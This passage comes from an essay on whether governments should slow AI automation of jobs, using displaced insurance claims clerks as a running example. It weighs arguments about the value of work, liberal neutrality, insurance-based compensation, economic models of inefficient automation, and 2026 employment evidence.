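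People can also find these goods outside their jobs, such as in a choir or a charity. Gheaus and Herzog answer that most people have to work for a living and have little time left for anything else. They argue that a labour market is unjust if it needlessly keeps people from goods that money can't buy and that most people consider an irreplaceable part of a good life. They add that as long as jobs take up so much time, everyone should have a fair chance to enjoy these goods at work.

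This argument works better against bad jobs than against job loss, because a displaced clerk has plenty of time. If she also has a secure income, there is much less reason to provide the goods through employment. The two philosophers accept that a basic income would significantly weaken their case.

Leisure may still be a poor substitute for some of what she had. *Good Work* criticises their account for underrating social contribution, and argues that most people will want work only if they want part of their lives to be about the good of others. A chess club would give the clerk skill and company, but not the chance to help people after a fire. Muirhead's *Just Work*, discussed in Humanum Review's *What Constitutes Good Work*, distinguishes the internal goods of an activity from external goods such as money. A benefits office can replace the clerk's pay, but she can get the satisfaction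 of resolving a difficult claim only by doing that work.

### The case for welcoming the end of work

Danaher's *In Defence of the Post-Work Future* (2019) argues that people should welcome the automation of work, defined as anything people do for economic reward. Danaher objects to the system as a whole and doesn't claim that contented workers are deluded. He argues that taking a job makes sense for each person, but when everyone does it, most workers end up with insecure contracts, bosses with too much power over them, unequal pay, and jobs that intrude on the rest of their lives. He thinks technology is making these problems worse. He also thinks that people who didn't need to work could do what they most wanted.

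However, he argues that machines capable of ending paid work would probably also outperform people at science and at relieving suffering, so the most meaningful unpaid activities might disappear too. He proposes a life of friendship, family and games instead. He uses the philosopher Bernard Suits's definition of a game as a voluntary triumph over unnecessary obstacles. Players can develop real skills and make real friends, even though winning doesn't make the world any better.

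Danaher gives good reason to doubt that people need jobs to live well. But he describes a society in which hardly anyone has to work and everyone shares in the wealth that machines create, through a basic income or something similar. The 200 clerks lose their jobs while most of their neighbours still work. And games, as he defines them, can provide excellence and community but not social contribution.

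### Evidence that work matters apart from income

It is hard to measure the value of work separately from pay, because people who lose one usually lose the other. Hussam, Kelley and colleagues (2022), in *The Psychosocial Value of Employment*, separated them in an experiment with 745 Rohingya refugees in Bangladesh, where the law bars refugees from formal jobs. The researchers divided the participants at random, by camp block, into three groups for eight weeks:

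- The control group received 50 taka a week, about $0.60, for answering a short survey.
- The cash group received 450 taka a week for the same survey.
- The work group earned an average of 450 taka a week for recording their neighbours' activities, on about three days a week and for some two and a half hours a day.

The cash and work groups received the same amount of money, so any difference between them comes from the work. The wellbeing index combines seven measures, including depression, stress and self-worth. Compared with the control group, work raised the index by 0.21 units, while cash raised it by 0.06, too little to distinguish from no effect. People in the work group were ten percentage points less likely to be depressed than the control group. They also did better on memory and arithmetic tests, a result that a wish to please the researchers could hardly explain.

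At the end, the researchers offered the work group one more week of work. About 70 percent were willing to do it without pay. More than half of the group preferred unpaid work to a brief survey that paid 200 taka, about as much as the average participant had in savings.

Hussam and colleagues warn against applying their results to other settings. The refugees had very little to do, and the job was light, part-time and for a considerate employer. The experiment also measured what idle people gain from a small job, which may differ from what a clerk loses when she is laid off after twenty years in her trade. But it shows that receiving the same money without working doesn't always make up for the lack of work, even among people who are very poor.

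Studies in richer countries also find a puzzling loss beyond income. *Happiness, Work, and Identity* (Hetschko, Knabe and Schöb, 2021) describes a German survey of more than 1,000 people. On a scale from 0 to 10, employed people rated their satisfaction with life at 7.1 on average and unemployed people at 4.4. But when both groups went through the previous day activity by activity, they reported feeling about equally good. The unemployed enjoyed similar activities less, but they had more time for pleasant ones, and work was among the least pleasant things that employed people did.

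Some of the gap in life satisfaction may arise because unhappy people are more likely to lose their jobs, but the three economists conclude that unemployment itself causes most of it. Lost income explains only part of this effect, and they cite an estimate that the rest is as bad as losing a further 80 percent of former income for men and 55 percent for women. For a clerk who earned $40,000 a year, that would be a further annual loss of $32,000 for a man or $22,000 for a woman.

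How much unemployment harms people therefore depends on what wellbeing is. The clerks may lose little besides money if wellbeing is how people feel from hour to hour, but they lose a great deal if it includes how they judge their lives.

### Whether the harm comes from a social norm

Hetschko and colleagues argue that unemployed people suffer mainly because their sense of identity is hurt when they break the norm that working-age adults should have a job and support themselves. In their view, unemployed people notice this when they assess their lives but largely forget it while they are cooking or seeing friends.

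Retirement offers a way to test this, because nobody expects pensioners to work. Hetschko, Knabe and Schöb (2014), in *Changing Identity*, followed Germans who went straight from unemployment into retirement. Their daily lives hardly changed, yet they became more satisfied. Their satisfaction rose by around 0.3 points out of 10, while people who retired from a job had no such gain, according to a summary quoted in Marginal Revolution's *What happens when the unemployed retire?* (2014). The summary also suggests that hope keeps unemployed people unhappy, so part of the gain might come from giving up the search for work. That seems less likely here, since most of these people had hardly been looking.

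If the norm matters, unemployment should hurt less where it is common. Several of the studies that Hetschko and colleagues review found this pattern, but Hajdu (2020) did not find it in European survey data, and suggests that the unemployment rate is a poor measure of the norm. A Swiss study measured the norm more directly, using local votes in a referendum on cutting unemployment benefits. The gap in life satisfaction between employed and unemployed people was smaller where fewer people voted for the cuts.

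The refugee experiment supports the same conclusion for men, whose community expects them to be the breadwinners. Work raised men's view of their own standing in the family and cash lowered it, while both raised women's view of theirs.

If much of the harm comes from a norm, providing jobs is only one remedy. A government could also try to make unemployment less shameful. Praising work as the mark of a good life may make things worse for people who can't find it. But changing the norm would probably not remove all the harm. Retirement raised satisfaction by much less than the 2.7 points that separated employed and unemployed people in the German survey, although the two figures come from different groups and the larger one also reflects lost income.

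### The neutrality objection

The Kaldor-Hicks sum already includes whatever a clerk would pay to keep doing her job. The value of work becomes a separate reason for state action if a government supports jobs on the grounds that work is better for people than leisure, regardless of how much they would pay to work.

State action based on the value of work conflicts with *liberal neutrality*, the principle that the state should not justify its power by a disputed view of what makes a life good. In 1987 Richard Arneson objected on these grounds to a right to meaningful work, writing that it "arbitrarily privileges" job satisfaction, and the people who favour it, over other equally worthwhile goods. Suppose one clerk wants interesting work and another wants long weekends and cheap insurance. It isn't obvious why the second should pay for what the first prefers.

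The philosopher Tom Parr bases the objection on a conflict between three attractive claims:

- The state should protect basic liberal rights, such as freedom of thought and conscience.
- The state may justify its power by any valid reason.
- The state should protect *political autonomy*, which people have when they can understand and accept the justification for the rules they live under.

A state can't let people think freely, act on any valid reason, and impose only rules whose justification all citizens can accept, though it can do any two of these. People who think freely reach different conclusions about how to live, so some of them will reject a reason even if it is valid. If the state acts on that reason anyway, they have to live under a rule whose justification they can't accept. The state could avoid this by suppressing free thought, but that would violate their rights. Liberals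 such as Rawls therefore give up the claim that any valid reason will do and restrict the state to reasons that all free and equal citizens can be expected to accept.

Even if a life with work is better than a life of leisure, a government couldn't use that to justify making customers pay for the clerks' retraining. A parent who stays at home to raise children could reasonably disagree that work makes a life better, and so could anyone Danaher has convinced. For the same reason, a government couldn't justify speeding up automation by claiming that leisure is better.

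Evidence that the unemployed are dissatisfied shows what people want for themselves, and a neutral government may take that into account. But it may not use the evidence to show how everyone ought to live.

### What cover people would buy

Rawls's difference principle measures advantage by goods that everyone presumably wants, which makes it look neutral. But officials can't use it to choose between retraining and higher benefits until somebody decides how much each of those goods counts. Parr emphasises Arneson's further point that more research wouldn't solve this *index problem*, because an official who knew exactly what each policy would do for every clerk still couldn't say which one made them better off.

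O'Neill would let voters set the weights, and Parr takes the idea seriously. Two policies can be on a par, meaning that neither is better but they aren't exactly equal. A society that votes for more free time over higher wages may then have a reason to stick to its choice, just as someone who has taken up the piano rather than the violin may have a reason to continue with it. But if voters all chose slightly higher wages because they had overlooked decisive reasons to prefer much more free time, their vote might make the policy legitimate, but Parr thinks it would not make it just.

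He prefers to ask what insurance people would buy. The idea comes from Dworkin, who imagined a fair insurance market in which everyone has the same amount to spend and can buy the same policies on the same terms. Buyers know how common a misfortune is but not how likely it is to happen to them, and they understand what each policy costs and does. A government owes its citizens at least the cover they would have chosen in such a market. It can't find out what each of them would have bought, so it has to work from widespread preferences.

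In the clerks' case, the $40 charge would be the premium for covering lost pay. Parr expects most people to want more than this, because benefits replace income but don't give anyone a difficult skill to practise, colleagues to talk to or customers who appreciate the work. He thinks people would also buy retraining, along with economic policies that create jobs for those who retrain. In the example, an extra $5 each would pay for $25,000 of training for every clerk who loses out.

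He doubts that many people would give up cheaper goods and more pleasant working conditions to slow automation, unless it became much faster than it is now. In *Automation, Unemployment, and Taxation* (2022), he concludes that society can embrace automation if it creates new job opportunities for the people it displaces. In a post for the Social Market Foundation, a British think tank, he recommends raising corporation tax rather than taxing automation.

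The figures in the example are closer than his confidence suggests. Blocking the software would cost each person $60 in lost savings, which is $20 more than the cover for lost pay. The extra $20 would also remove the risk of losing the work itself. At odds of one in 5,000, that is worth paying for anyone who values the work itself at more than $100,000. The clerk described earlier would have wanted $150,000 to give up the work itself but could have offered only $70,000 to get it back, so she might favor blocking the software or oppose it. If retraining reliably led to work she liked as much, however, she could get nearly the same protection for $45.

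### If people would insure only their income

Some people might insure only their pay and look for company and purpose on their own. If most people would choose this, Parr's argument supports benefits alone. He could reply that they were undervaluing work only if they had the facts wrong. Otherwise, he would be making the judgement that neutrality excludes.

Even people who value work might prefer cash, because a clerk with $225,000 can spend $25,000 of it on a course or on something else. The case for insuring more than income is therefore strongest for things that one person can't buy, such as a local economy that needs the clerk's new skills.

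The refugees who turned down money in order to work are evidence against the income-only view, although they had few other ways to spend their time. The large drop in life satisfaction among the unemployed is further evidence, since well-informed insurance buyers would know about it. But people may want jobs partly because others look down on the unemployed. The imaginary insurance market takes such preferences as given, so it could end up paying to help people escape a stigma when reducing the stigma would be cheaper and kinder.

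If the government follows typical preferences and provides retraining because most people would buy it, those who would not still have to pay for it. Parr admits that this is less than ideal. He can still defend the policy as neutral, because the government is relying on what people want and not on whether they are right to want it, but this defence may not satisfy workers who would rather have the cash.

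Governments may also have a reason to offer jobs that doesn't depend on how much people value work. Arneson (1990), in *Is Work Special?*, defends guaranteed jobs for the long-term unemployed poor, partly because a job offer screens out "nonneedy bohemians" who would take cash but not a job. This screening could direct a limited budget to people who need it, but it doesn't help those who need support and are too ill to work.

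### Replies from people who reject neutrality

*Perfectionists* hold that the state may promote good ways of living. Gheaus and Herzog accept a mild form of this view, in which the four goods of work improve people's lives at least when people want them. They also argue that labour markets already favour some ways of life, because the rules suit workers who care mainly about money and have nobody to look after. But as they recognise, neutrality concerns the reasons for a law rather than its effects. Their argument shows that a neutral state can leave people without goods they badly want, which is a serious drawback of neutrality but does not make it inconsistent.

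Arneson (2009) later abandoned the objection in *Meaningful Work and Market Socialism Revisited*, in line with his broader rejection of neutrality. Keat (2009), in *Reply to Arneson*, agreed that the state may legitimately promote meaningful work, but defended another part of Arneson's 1987 article against Arneson himself.

Perfectionism doesn't always favour keeping existing jobs. Clark (2017), in *Good work*, holds that a good life consists in fully developing human capacities, including the capacities to choose, make things and deal with other people. By that standard, and by Satz's standard of equal citizenship, finding the clerks better work could matter more than preserving their old jobs. The philosopher Michael Sandel is more concerned with who gets credit. According to Noema's *The Quest For Contributive Justice*, he traces much popular resentment to the sense that money and prestige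 go to people who manage money rather than to those who produce valuable goods. Keeping the clerks on as a favour would do little to address that resentment, and might make them feel less useful.

A more modest reply compares work with parks and museums. Voters pay for these even though some never visit, and few people think this wrongs anyone. Voters might support work in the same way, because they want to live in a society that offers it. Whether neutrality permits this depends on which decisions it covers. Parr applies it to political power in general, but in one of the passages he quotes, Rawls writes about "fundamental political questions". If neutrality covers only such questions, a majority may spend public money on retraining or public jobs without proving that work is better than leisure, as long as it respects everyone's basic rights.

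The comparison works best for programmes that anyone can use. A park is open to the whole town, whereas a rule that protects 200 claims jobs helps 200 people and raises everyone else's premiums, like the trucking rules that Stewart criticised. The comparison also doesn't justify making people work. *Liberalism, Perfectionism and Workfare* (2009) defends a liberal perfectionism that allows the state to enhance people's autonomy, but argues that even such policies can't be obligatory. On this view, voters may pay for jobs, just as they may pay for a museum that no one has to visit, but they may not cut off the benefits of a clerk who turns a job down.

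## When slower automation is also more efficient

Economists have built several models in which firms automate faster than is efficient. Where such a model fits the facts, a government can justify slowing the insurer's automation without appealing to fairness, security or the value of work. This justification depends on how widely the models apply and whether the labour market in 2026 resembles the one they describe.

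### Constrained inefficiency

When software lowers the pay of claims clerks, anyone who still employs clerks gains what the clerks lose, so economists don't usually treat a change in wages or prices as inefficient. But this reasoning assumes everyone can borrow and save on the same terms.

Suppose a laid-off clerk has no savings and expects to earn a decent wage again in two years. She would borrow $1,000 now even if she had to repay $1,500 then. An insurance customer with savings would lend $1,000 now for any repayment above $1,100 in two years. Both would gain from a loan with a repayment of $1,300, but the clerk cannot guarantee that she will repay it, so nobody lends to her.

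The obvious remedy is a public loan or grant. *Constrained inefficiency* is a harder test because it assumes that the government can't provide one either, perhaps because it doesn't know who has lost income to automation. The market outcome is constrained inefficient if the government could still make somebody better off and nobody worse off with the cruder tools it does have, such as a tax on all automation equipment. Slower automation in effect replaces the loan that no bank would make, because it keeps clerks' pay up in the years when they are short of cash and gives up some income in later years when they aren't.

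### Displaced workers who can't borrow

*Inefficient Automation*, by the economists Martin Beraja and Nathan Zorzi, models this mechanism. In their model, firms can automate some occupations but not others. Automation lowers wages in the occupations that can be automated, so workers try to leave them. They can move only occasionally, and some spend time unemployed or retraining before they start a new occupation. Those who move lose some productivity permanently because their old skills don't carry over. Their income drops and then partly recovers.

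Displaced workers who expect their incomes to recover want to borrow against that future income, but in the model they can't. Firms compare the costs and savings of automation over time using the market interest rate, which reflects the patience of people who aren't short of money. As a result, firms ignore the timing of displaced workers' losses.

The argument requires both frictions. If workers could borrow freely, the timing of their income wouldn't matter. If they could move at once, they would still lose some productivity, but the loss would be permanent from the first day, so a loan would not help. The argument therefore covers only the temporary part of a clerk's loss. Earning 25 percent less for the rest of her career is worse than a cash shortage, but in this model the permanent part of her loss is a matter of distribution rather than efficiency.

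In the simple version of the model, the government can make displaced workers better off and leave everyone else exactly as well off as before. This requires both a tax on automation, which raises displaced workers' income early on, and a policy that discourages some of them from moving to other occupations. The second policy compensates the other workers for the tax by protecting wages in the occupations the displaced workers would have entered.

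Beraja and Zorzi then fitted a richer version of their model, which includes unemployment benefits and income taxes, to US data since 1980. Without intervention, automation in this model takes 16 years to get halfway to its final level. The best policy lengthens this to 22 years. It requires a tax on automation investment that starts at about 5 percent, rises to around 7 percent over a decade and falls to roughly zero by year 25.

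The gains from slowing automation are small. The published version of *Inefficient Automation* reports an overall welfare gain equivalent to a 0.20 percent rise in consumption, or about $100 a year for someone who spends $50,000. Workers in automated occupations gain 0.80 percent, while other workers lose 0.19 percent and people who enter the labour market later lose 0.08 percent. The 2022 draft reported an overall gain of 4 percent, or $2,000 a year for the same person, so citing it overstates the published estimate by a factor of twenty.

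This version leaves out the policy that compensated other workers, because such programmes have a mixed record. Without it, the slowdown is no longer a Pareto improvement, though it passes something closer to the Kaldor-Hicks test. The economists chose weights that remove any motive to redistribute, and under those weights the gains exceed the losses. The slowdown is therefore efficient only in the weaker sense, because it leaves some people worse off without compensation.

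It is uncertain whether the mechanism applies to claims software. Beraja and Zorzi point out that language-processing AI tends to affect better-paid workers, who can borrow more easily than the factory workers and cashiers whom robots replace. But in their numerical experiments, the gains from a slowdown were larger when the wage gap opened faster than it did in the historical data, and AI may well spread faster than industrial robots did. The automation in their model also adds little to living standards, raising consumption by only 5.3 percent after 40 years, so delaying a technology with bigger benefits would mean giving up more.

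### The queue for retraining

Displaced workers can also make it harder for one another to adjust. *Too fast to adjust*, by the economist Eduardo Levy Yeyati, holds the final amount of automation fixed and varies only the speed. In its model, technology eventually takes over 35 percent of the economy's work. A tenth of that has already happened at the start, so 31.5 percent of the workforce still has to be displaced at either speed. On the slower path, adoption takes 14.6 years to go from 10 to 90 percent of its final level, and 2.6 percent of the workforce lose their jobs each year at the peak. The faster path takes 4.4 years and peaks at 8.75 percent a year.

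Retraining needs teachers, places and time, and nobody can expand these overnight. In the model, the number of people who complete retraining and find work each year is

Z × (1 − e^(−1.26 × U ÷ Z))

where U is the number of displaced workers still retraining or looking for work and Z is the most the system can handle in a year. The figure of 1.26 comes from US training records. It means that a worker in an empty system would take a little over nine months on average.

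Suppose a region with a million workers has a capacity of 26,250 a year, the level in Levy Yeyati's main case. If 10,000 people are in the system, about 10,000 complete it per year, so each can expect to take about a year. If 50,000 are in it, only about 23,900 finish per year, and each can expect to take more than two years. If another 1,000 then arrive, they have the same chance as everybody else, so about 470 of them will finish within a year. But total completions rise by only about 110, because the other 360 of those 470 finish in place of people who were there before them.

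An employer who lays off clerks delays other people's retraining but pays nothing for that delay. This is a *congestion externality*, like the delay that one more car causes other drivers on a crowded road.

A long queue also makes it more attractive for workers in the model to leave the labour force for disability benefits or early retirement. On the faster path, they wait longer for a new job, and the jobs they retrain for pay less because many people enter them at once. The share who leave for good rises from 8 to 26 percent of displaced workers, or from about 2.5 to 8.2 percent of the entire workforce.

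Faster automation also has a benefit, because the economy gets the new technology's output sooner. Levy Yeyati calculates that the faster path is better only if the technology raises labour productivity by at least 7.2 percent once adoption is complete, or by 12 percent if only market output counts. The welfare threshold of 7.2 percent is lower because it treats time outside the labour force as worth 58 percent of the earnings a person gives up, based on an experiment with job applicants. If that time were worth 30 percent, the threshold would be 9.5 percent. Given how dissatisfied unemployed people are with their lives, the lower valuation may be more accurate for workers who never wanted to stop working.

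The paper uses OECD estimates that AI will raise productivity by between 4.1 and 9.4 percent over ten years. Faster automation is therefore worthwhile if the gain is at the top of that range, but not if it is at the bottom.

For a single employer, the important question is when to automate. Someone displaced at the peak of the slower transition costs other users of the system 1.29 years of average earnings, compared with 0.46 years for someone displaced five years later. By waiting those five years, the insurer would save other users 0.83 years of average earnings per clerk, or about $61,000 at the average pay in the model. It would also save each clerk roughly half a year of her own pay, about $18,000. These benefits total $79,000, but customers would give up five years of savings at $25,000 a year, worth about $85,000 when discounted in the same way. The insurer should therefore go ahead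 without waiting, though the margin is small. If the software saved $20,000 a year per clerk instead, waiting would be better for the economy as a whole but still worse for the insurer, so the efficiency case for delay is strongest for technologies that save little.

The calculation depends heavily on how many people an economy can retrain in a year, which nobody has measured and for which Levy Yeyati assumes a value. If that capacity is twice as large as in the main case, the faster path breaks even at a productivity gain of 3.4 percent. The result is just as sensitive to the amount of automation. The break-even gain is 3.8 percent if 25 percent of work is eventually automated, and 9.9 percent if 45 percent is.

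At the peak, doubling capacity would also cut the cost that each displaced worker imposes on others from 1.29 years of earnings to 0.31. The same efficiency argument therefore supports adding training places first where a government can do so quickly enough, and slowing automation where new places would take years to create.

### Firms that lay off each other's customers

The third mechanism is reduced consumer spending. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, start from the fact that workers are also customers. A firm that lays off staff keeps all the savings, but when those people spend less, other firms bear most of the lost sales.

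Their model has N identical firms in one sector. Each decides what share of its tasks, α, to automate. Four quantities determine the choice:

- *s*, the saving in wages from each automated task
- *k*, which measures how quickly tasks become harder to automate as a firm works through them, so that the next one costs kα to integrate
- *ℓ*, the spending that the sector loses for each worker displaced
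- *N*, the number of firms, which share the sector's sales equally

When a firm automates one more task, it saves s, pays kα and loses ℓ/N in sales. It stops when these balance:

s − kα − ℓ/N = 0, so α = (s − ℓ/N) ÷ k

If all the firms decided together, they would count the whole of the lost spending:

s − kα − ℓ = 0, so α = (s − ℓ) ÷ k

Subtracting the second from the first gives the excess:

ℓ(1 − 1/N) ÷ k

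Excess automation grows with the number of firms. A monopolist has none, since N is 1 and all the lost sales are its own. Every firm in the model can see what is happening to demand, but each still does better by automating, whatever the others do.

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas give an example in which software costs 30 percent of a worker's wage, displaced workers recover 30 percent of their income, and workers spend half of what they earn in the sector. Replacing a worker who earns $40,000 with $12,000 software saves her employer $28,000. She loses $28,000 in income, so she spends $14,000 less in the sector. With a very large number of firms, each ignores its tiny share of that lost spending and automates up to 28,000 ÷ k, twice the 14,000 ÷ k they would choose together. If k is $40,000, they automate 70 percent of tasks instead of 35 percent. Seven firms would automate 65 percent.

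The result looks alarming partly because the basic model assumes that owners spend none of their profits in the sector. That is reasonable for a narrow sector such as insurance, but nobody spends half their pay on insurance. If people spent 5 percent of their pay there, the sector would lose $1,400 per displaced worker, and its firms would automate only about 5 percent more than the cooperative rate. People could spend half their pay in a sector only if it made up a large part of the economy, and then owners would surely spend money in it too.

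Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas also relax this assumption. If tasks never get harder to automate, the problem disappears once owners spend a large enough share of their profits in the sector (half, in the illustration). If tasks do get harder, owners' spending only narrows the gap. With seven firms and owners who spend half their profits in the sector, the rate falls from 65 percent to about 61 percent, still far above 35 percent. The last tasks a firm automates yield hardly any profit after integration costs, so owners gain little to spend, but the sector still loses just as much spending from each displaced worker.

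The benchmark is a more serious problem. The cooperative rate maximises the firms' combined profits, so it is the rate a cartel would choose. Output in the basic model is fixed. When spending falls, firms sell the same quantity at a lower price, so customers save whatever the firms lose in revenue. In the illustration, going from 35 to 70 percent automation reduces profits by $2,450 per task but lowers the price by $4,900. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas acknowledge in an extension of the model that measuring welfare in money understates the benefit of cheaper goods, and the same applies here. Firms would prefer less automation because, like a cartel, they benefit from higher prices, so their preference is not evidence that the higher rate is inefficient.

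The loss in the illustration falls on the displaced workers, who recover only 30 percent of their income. If they are idle when they could be producing something, the economy is wasting their labour. The case for slower automation then depends on why they can't find work.

If the reason for an automation tax is too little spending, a central bank can instead cut interest rates, and a government can cut taxes or spend more. The model's finding that a universal basic income has no effect on automation doesn't rule this out, because the basic income there is a fixed sum that firms receive as sales whatever they do. A central bank that aims to keep total spending on course adds more stimulus when layoffs reduce demand. If it succeeds, one firm's layoffs no longer reduce other firms' sales on average, and the reason for the tax largely disappears.

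Stimulus may not succeed. Interest rates can hit their lower limit, legislatures act slowly, and cheaper credit might revive housebuilding without helping a town that depended on claims-processing jobs. Stimulus also doesn't give clerks the skills that the available jobs require. The demand argument for slowing layoffs is weak in ordinary times, though it would be worth taking seriously in a deep slump with interest rates near zero.

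In the paper's model, wage insurance or retraining that fully replaced displaced workers' lost pay would remove the excess, even though the abstract states that only an automation tax can solve the problem. This is because the excess is proportional to ℓ, which falls to zero if displaced workers recover all their income. In practice, they have rarely come close to doing so.

### Junior jobs and efficient harm

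Automation can do lasting damage even when it is efficient. *Immiserizing Automation* (Asriyan, Reichardt and Shelegia, 2026) studies jobs in which people learn the skills they need for better ones later. A trainee at the insurer might handle burst-pipe claims for some years before she is ready to investigate fraud. If software takes over those claims, fewer people may learn to investigate fraud.

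In their model, workers choose between a career that rewards experience and one that doesn't. Suppose the first pays $40,000 a year in the first half of a working life and $80,000 in the second, while the other pays $56,000 throughout. If people need $1.50 later to make up for $1 now, a worker with average talent for the first career finds the two equally attractive. The first career is more productive, at $60,000 a year on average, but most of the pay comes in the second half.

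Then software arrives that does junior work slightly more cheaply than people do. Junior pay falls to $39,000, because firms won't pay people more than the software costs. Senior pay rises by about the same amount, to $81,000, because the cheaper junior work makes senior workers more valuable. Average pay in the career is still about $60,000, but slightly more of it now comes late, so the worker in the example picks the other job. She produces $56,000 a year instead of $60,000. The software saves too little to offset this loss, so the economy's long-run output is lower than if nobody had invented it.

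This outcome is Pareto efficient, so any policy that prevented the long-run decline would leave somebody worse off. In the basic model, everyone can borrow, nobody has market power and all workers earn what they add to output. The people who gain are those already in senior jobs when the software arrives, since they get the higher senior wage without having lived on the lower junior one. Output also rises at first, while the economy still has its old stock of experienced workers.

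However, Asriyan and colleagues prove that automating junior work always raises long-run output if the savings are large enough. When they applied a version of their model to industrial robots in the United States, realistic savings had a positive overall effect, although people leaving the labour force cancelled out nearly all the growth in GDP. They also found that industries where robots took over mainly junior tasks lost more jobs and ended up with older workforces.

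*Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2026) models the same worry but reaches a different conclusion. In the model, beginners learn by working beside experts, and they would pay a lot to work beside the best ones. They can't, because they have no savings, banks won't lend against knowledge they can't repossess, and wages can't go below zero. Beginners can offer only their labour, which automation makes less valuable. Automation can therefore push them towards weaker mentors, which slows the spread of good practice and reduces growth, even if the number of entry-level jobs stays the same. This is a market failure, because the best experts don't take full account of what their trainees would go on to earn. Ide adds that the effect can go the other way if automation frees experts to supervise more people.

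Economists could therefore disagree about whether the loss of trainee jobs is inefficient, depending on whether they think trainees can pay for what they learn, through a loan or a lower wage. Ide assumes that their ability to pay is limited, which seems more realistic for a 22-year-old without rich parents. But even if trainees could borrow as much as they liked, people might reasonably object to a change that enriches today's senior staff and leaves later generations with a less productive economy. That objection is about fairness between generations, and better access to credit would not resolve it.

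### Is displacement outrunning new work?

The models of borrowing, retraining and demand apply only if automation displaces workers faster than they can find other work. There is little sign of this so far. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2026), a Stanford study of payroll records covering millions of US workers up to June 2026, found no evidence of widespread job displacement across the economy.

It did find that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI was 19 percent below where it would have been if it had kept up with that of their peers in less exposed work. The gap has widened steadily since the researchers first reported it in August 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap. Roughly half of the shortfall reflects growth in the less exposed occupations, so it doesn't mean that 19 percent of the exposed jobs vanished.

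Economists at the Dallas Fed, a regional branch of the US central bank, studied the fall in young workers' employment in occupations exposed to AI. The main cause was that fewer people were entering these jobs directly from outside the workforce, as graduates do when they leave college. Layoffs and unemployed people's difficulty finding work mattered less. The economists concluded that AI had so far had only a slight effect on total unemployment.

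Other researchers doubt that AI has hurt even the young. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, used official survey data for June to August 2026, when a new class had just entered the market. Unemployment among recent graduates did not jump from earlier summers or rise significantly relative to older graduates or young people without degrees. Including people who wanted a job but weren't looking for one added nearly two percentage points to the rate, but there was still no significant increase in 2026. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* (2026) notes that unemployment had risen over three years for young workers with and without degrees, although those without are much less likely to do work exposed to AI. That suggests the cause is a weak job market more than technology. The Yale Budget Lab, a policy research centre,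 also found no clear link between AI and employment in an October analysis, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026).

These findings conflict less than they seem. The Stanford researchers compared occupations, while Fairlie and Wu compared groups of people. A graduate who would once have become a junior programmer and now works in a hospital office widens the gap the Stanford researchers found but isn't unemployed. Whether that graduate is worse off depends on the new job's pay and prospects, which neither comparison measures. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn’t AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* (2026) suggests a possible reason the rest of the job market has stayed calm. AI may take over many tasks within jobs, but perhaps not the jobs themselves.

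Recorded job losses from AI are also far below what the models assume. Even on Levy Yeyati's slower path, 2.6 percent of the workforce lose their jobs in the worst year, which would be about 4.5 million people in the United States. The tally of job cuts that US employers attribute to AI omits people whom firms never hired, but the 2026 tally would have to be too low by a factor of about thirty for actual losses to reach that level. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas accept that displacement on the scale their argument needs had not appeared when they wrote.

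The evidence therefore gives a government little reason to tax automation in 2026 on the ground that laid-off workers are overwhelming banks, training centres or shops. It fits the worry about junior jobs much better, but economists disagree about whether that outcome is inefficient. Data that end in the summer of 2026 can't rule out a faster wave later. A sensible response is to watch for the signs that each model predicts, such as longer waits for retraining and more displaced workers leaving the labour force, and to have legislation ready, because a tax that took three years to pass would miss most of a transition that lasted 4.4 years.

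### What other values still have to justify

Suppose the wave does come and the government corrects every failure in these models. It lends to displaced workers, opens enough training places, keeps total spending steady and slows automation wherever those measures fall short. The insurer then installs its software at the efficient speed, but some of its clerks still never get back to their old pay. Efficiency gives no further reason to help them, so some other value would have to justify the $40 charge on customers.

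A well-paid senior underwriter with savings and good credit can get through two years of low income without help, so the borrowing argument gives no reason to slow the adoption of software that replaces her. Any claim she has to more notice or a share of the gains must rest on something like her legitimate expectations.

Efficiency also justifies a slowdown only for a limited time. The efficient automation tax in Beraja and Zorzi's *Inefficient Automation* falls to zero after about 25 years, so the model's efficiency argument doesn't support a permanent tax. They also show that a government that valued equity as well would tax automation more heavily than efficiency requires, and Nils Lehr and Pascual Restrepo likewise defend gradual change on distributional grounds. In Beraja and Zorzi's fitted model, efficiency alone supports lengthening the half-life of automation from 16 years to 22.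 A legislature that wanted a half-life of 30 years would be asking other workers and future entrants to give up income for the extra eight years, and would owe them an explanation of what that sacrifice was for.

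## Compensating displaced workers or slowing the change

Instead of slowing automation to help the workers it harms, a government could let the insurer install its software at once and pay the clerks for what they lose. Supporters of gradualism, the policy of spreading a disruptive change over a longer time, therefore need to show that slower change helps workers in ways money can't, or that workers won't receive the money.

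### Polanyi on the pace of change

In *The Great Transformation* (1944), Karl Polanyi argued that governments often have more power over the speed of an economic change than over its direction. His example was enclosure in Tudor England, when landowners turned shared fields and commons into private pasture. Raising sheep for wool was profitable but took fewer workers than growing crops, so villagers lost work as well as land. The Crown passed laws against enclosure for generations but did not stop the practice.

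Polanyi argued that the Tudors and early Stuarts slowed enclosure enough for people to bear it, although many historians had concluded that their laws against it were futile. He wrote that the rate of a change is "often of no less importance than the direction of the change itself". The wool trade eventually created new jobs in cloth-making, but whether a displaced family lived to benefit depended on how quickly those jobs appeared compared with how quickly the old work disappeared.

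The dates of enclosure make it hard to confirm Polanyi's view that the Crown slowed the process. The historian J. R. Wordie estimated in 1983 that landowners had enclosed about 45 percent of England by 1500. They enclosed only about 2 percent more in the sixteenth century, then 24 percent in the seventeenth. Polanyi could credit the Crown for the low sixteenth-century figure, but population growth was also pushing up the price of grain. That made it less attractive to replace crops with sheep whatever the law was, so the Crown may have had little enclosure to slow.

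Polanyi's point applies beyond Tudor England. If new jobs appear at a fixed rate, losing old jobs more slowly leaves fewer people without work. But the villagers he wrote about had no welfare state, whereas a modern government can support people until they find new work.

### The case for letting the change run

The main objection to gradualism is that taxes and benefits can help the losers at a lower cost. The second welfare theorem supports this in principle. Bruenig (2026) makes a more practical case in *Labor-saving technologies 🤝 the welfare state*, arguing that rich countries already support many people who don't work, through unemployment benefits, free education and public health care, and that more productive technology makes such programmes easier to afford.

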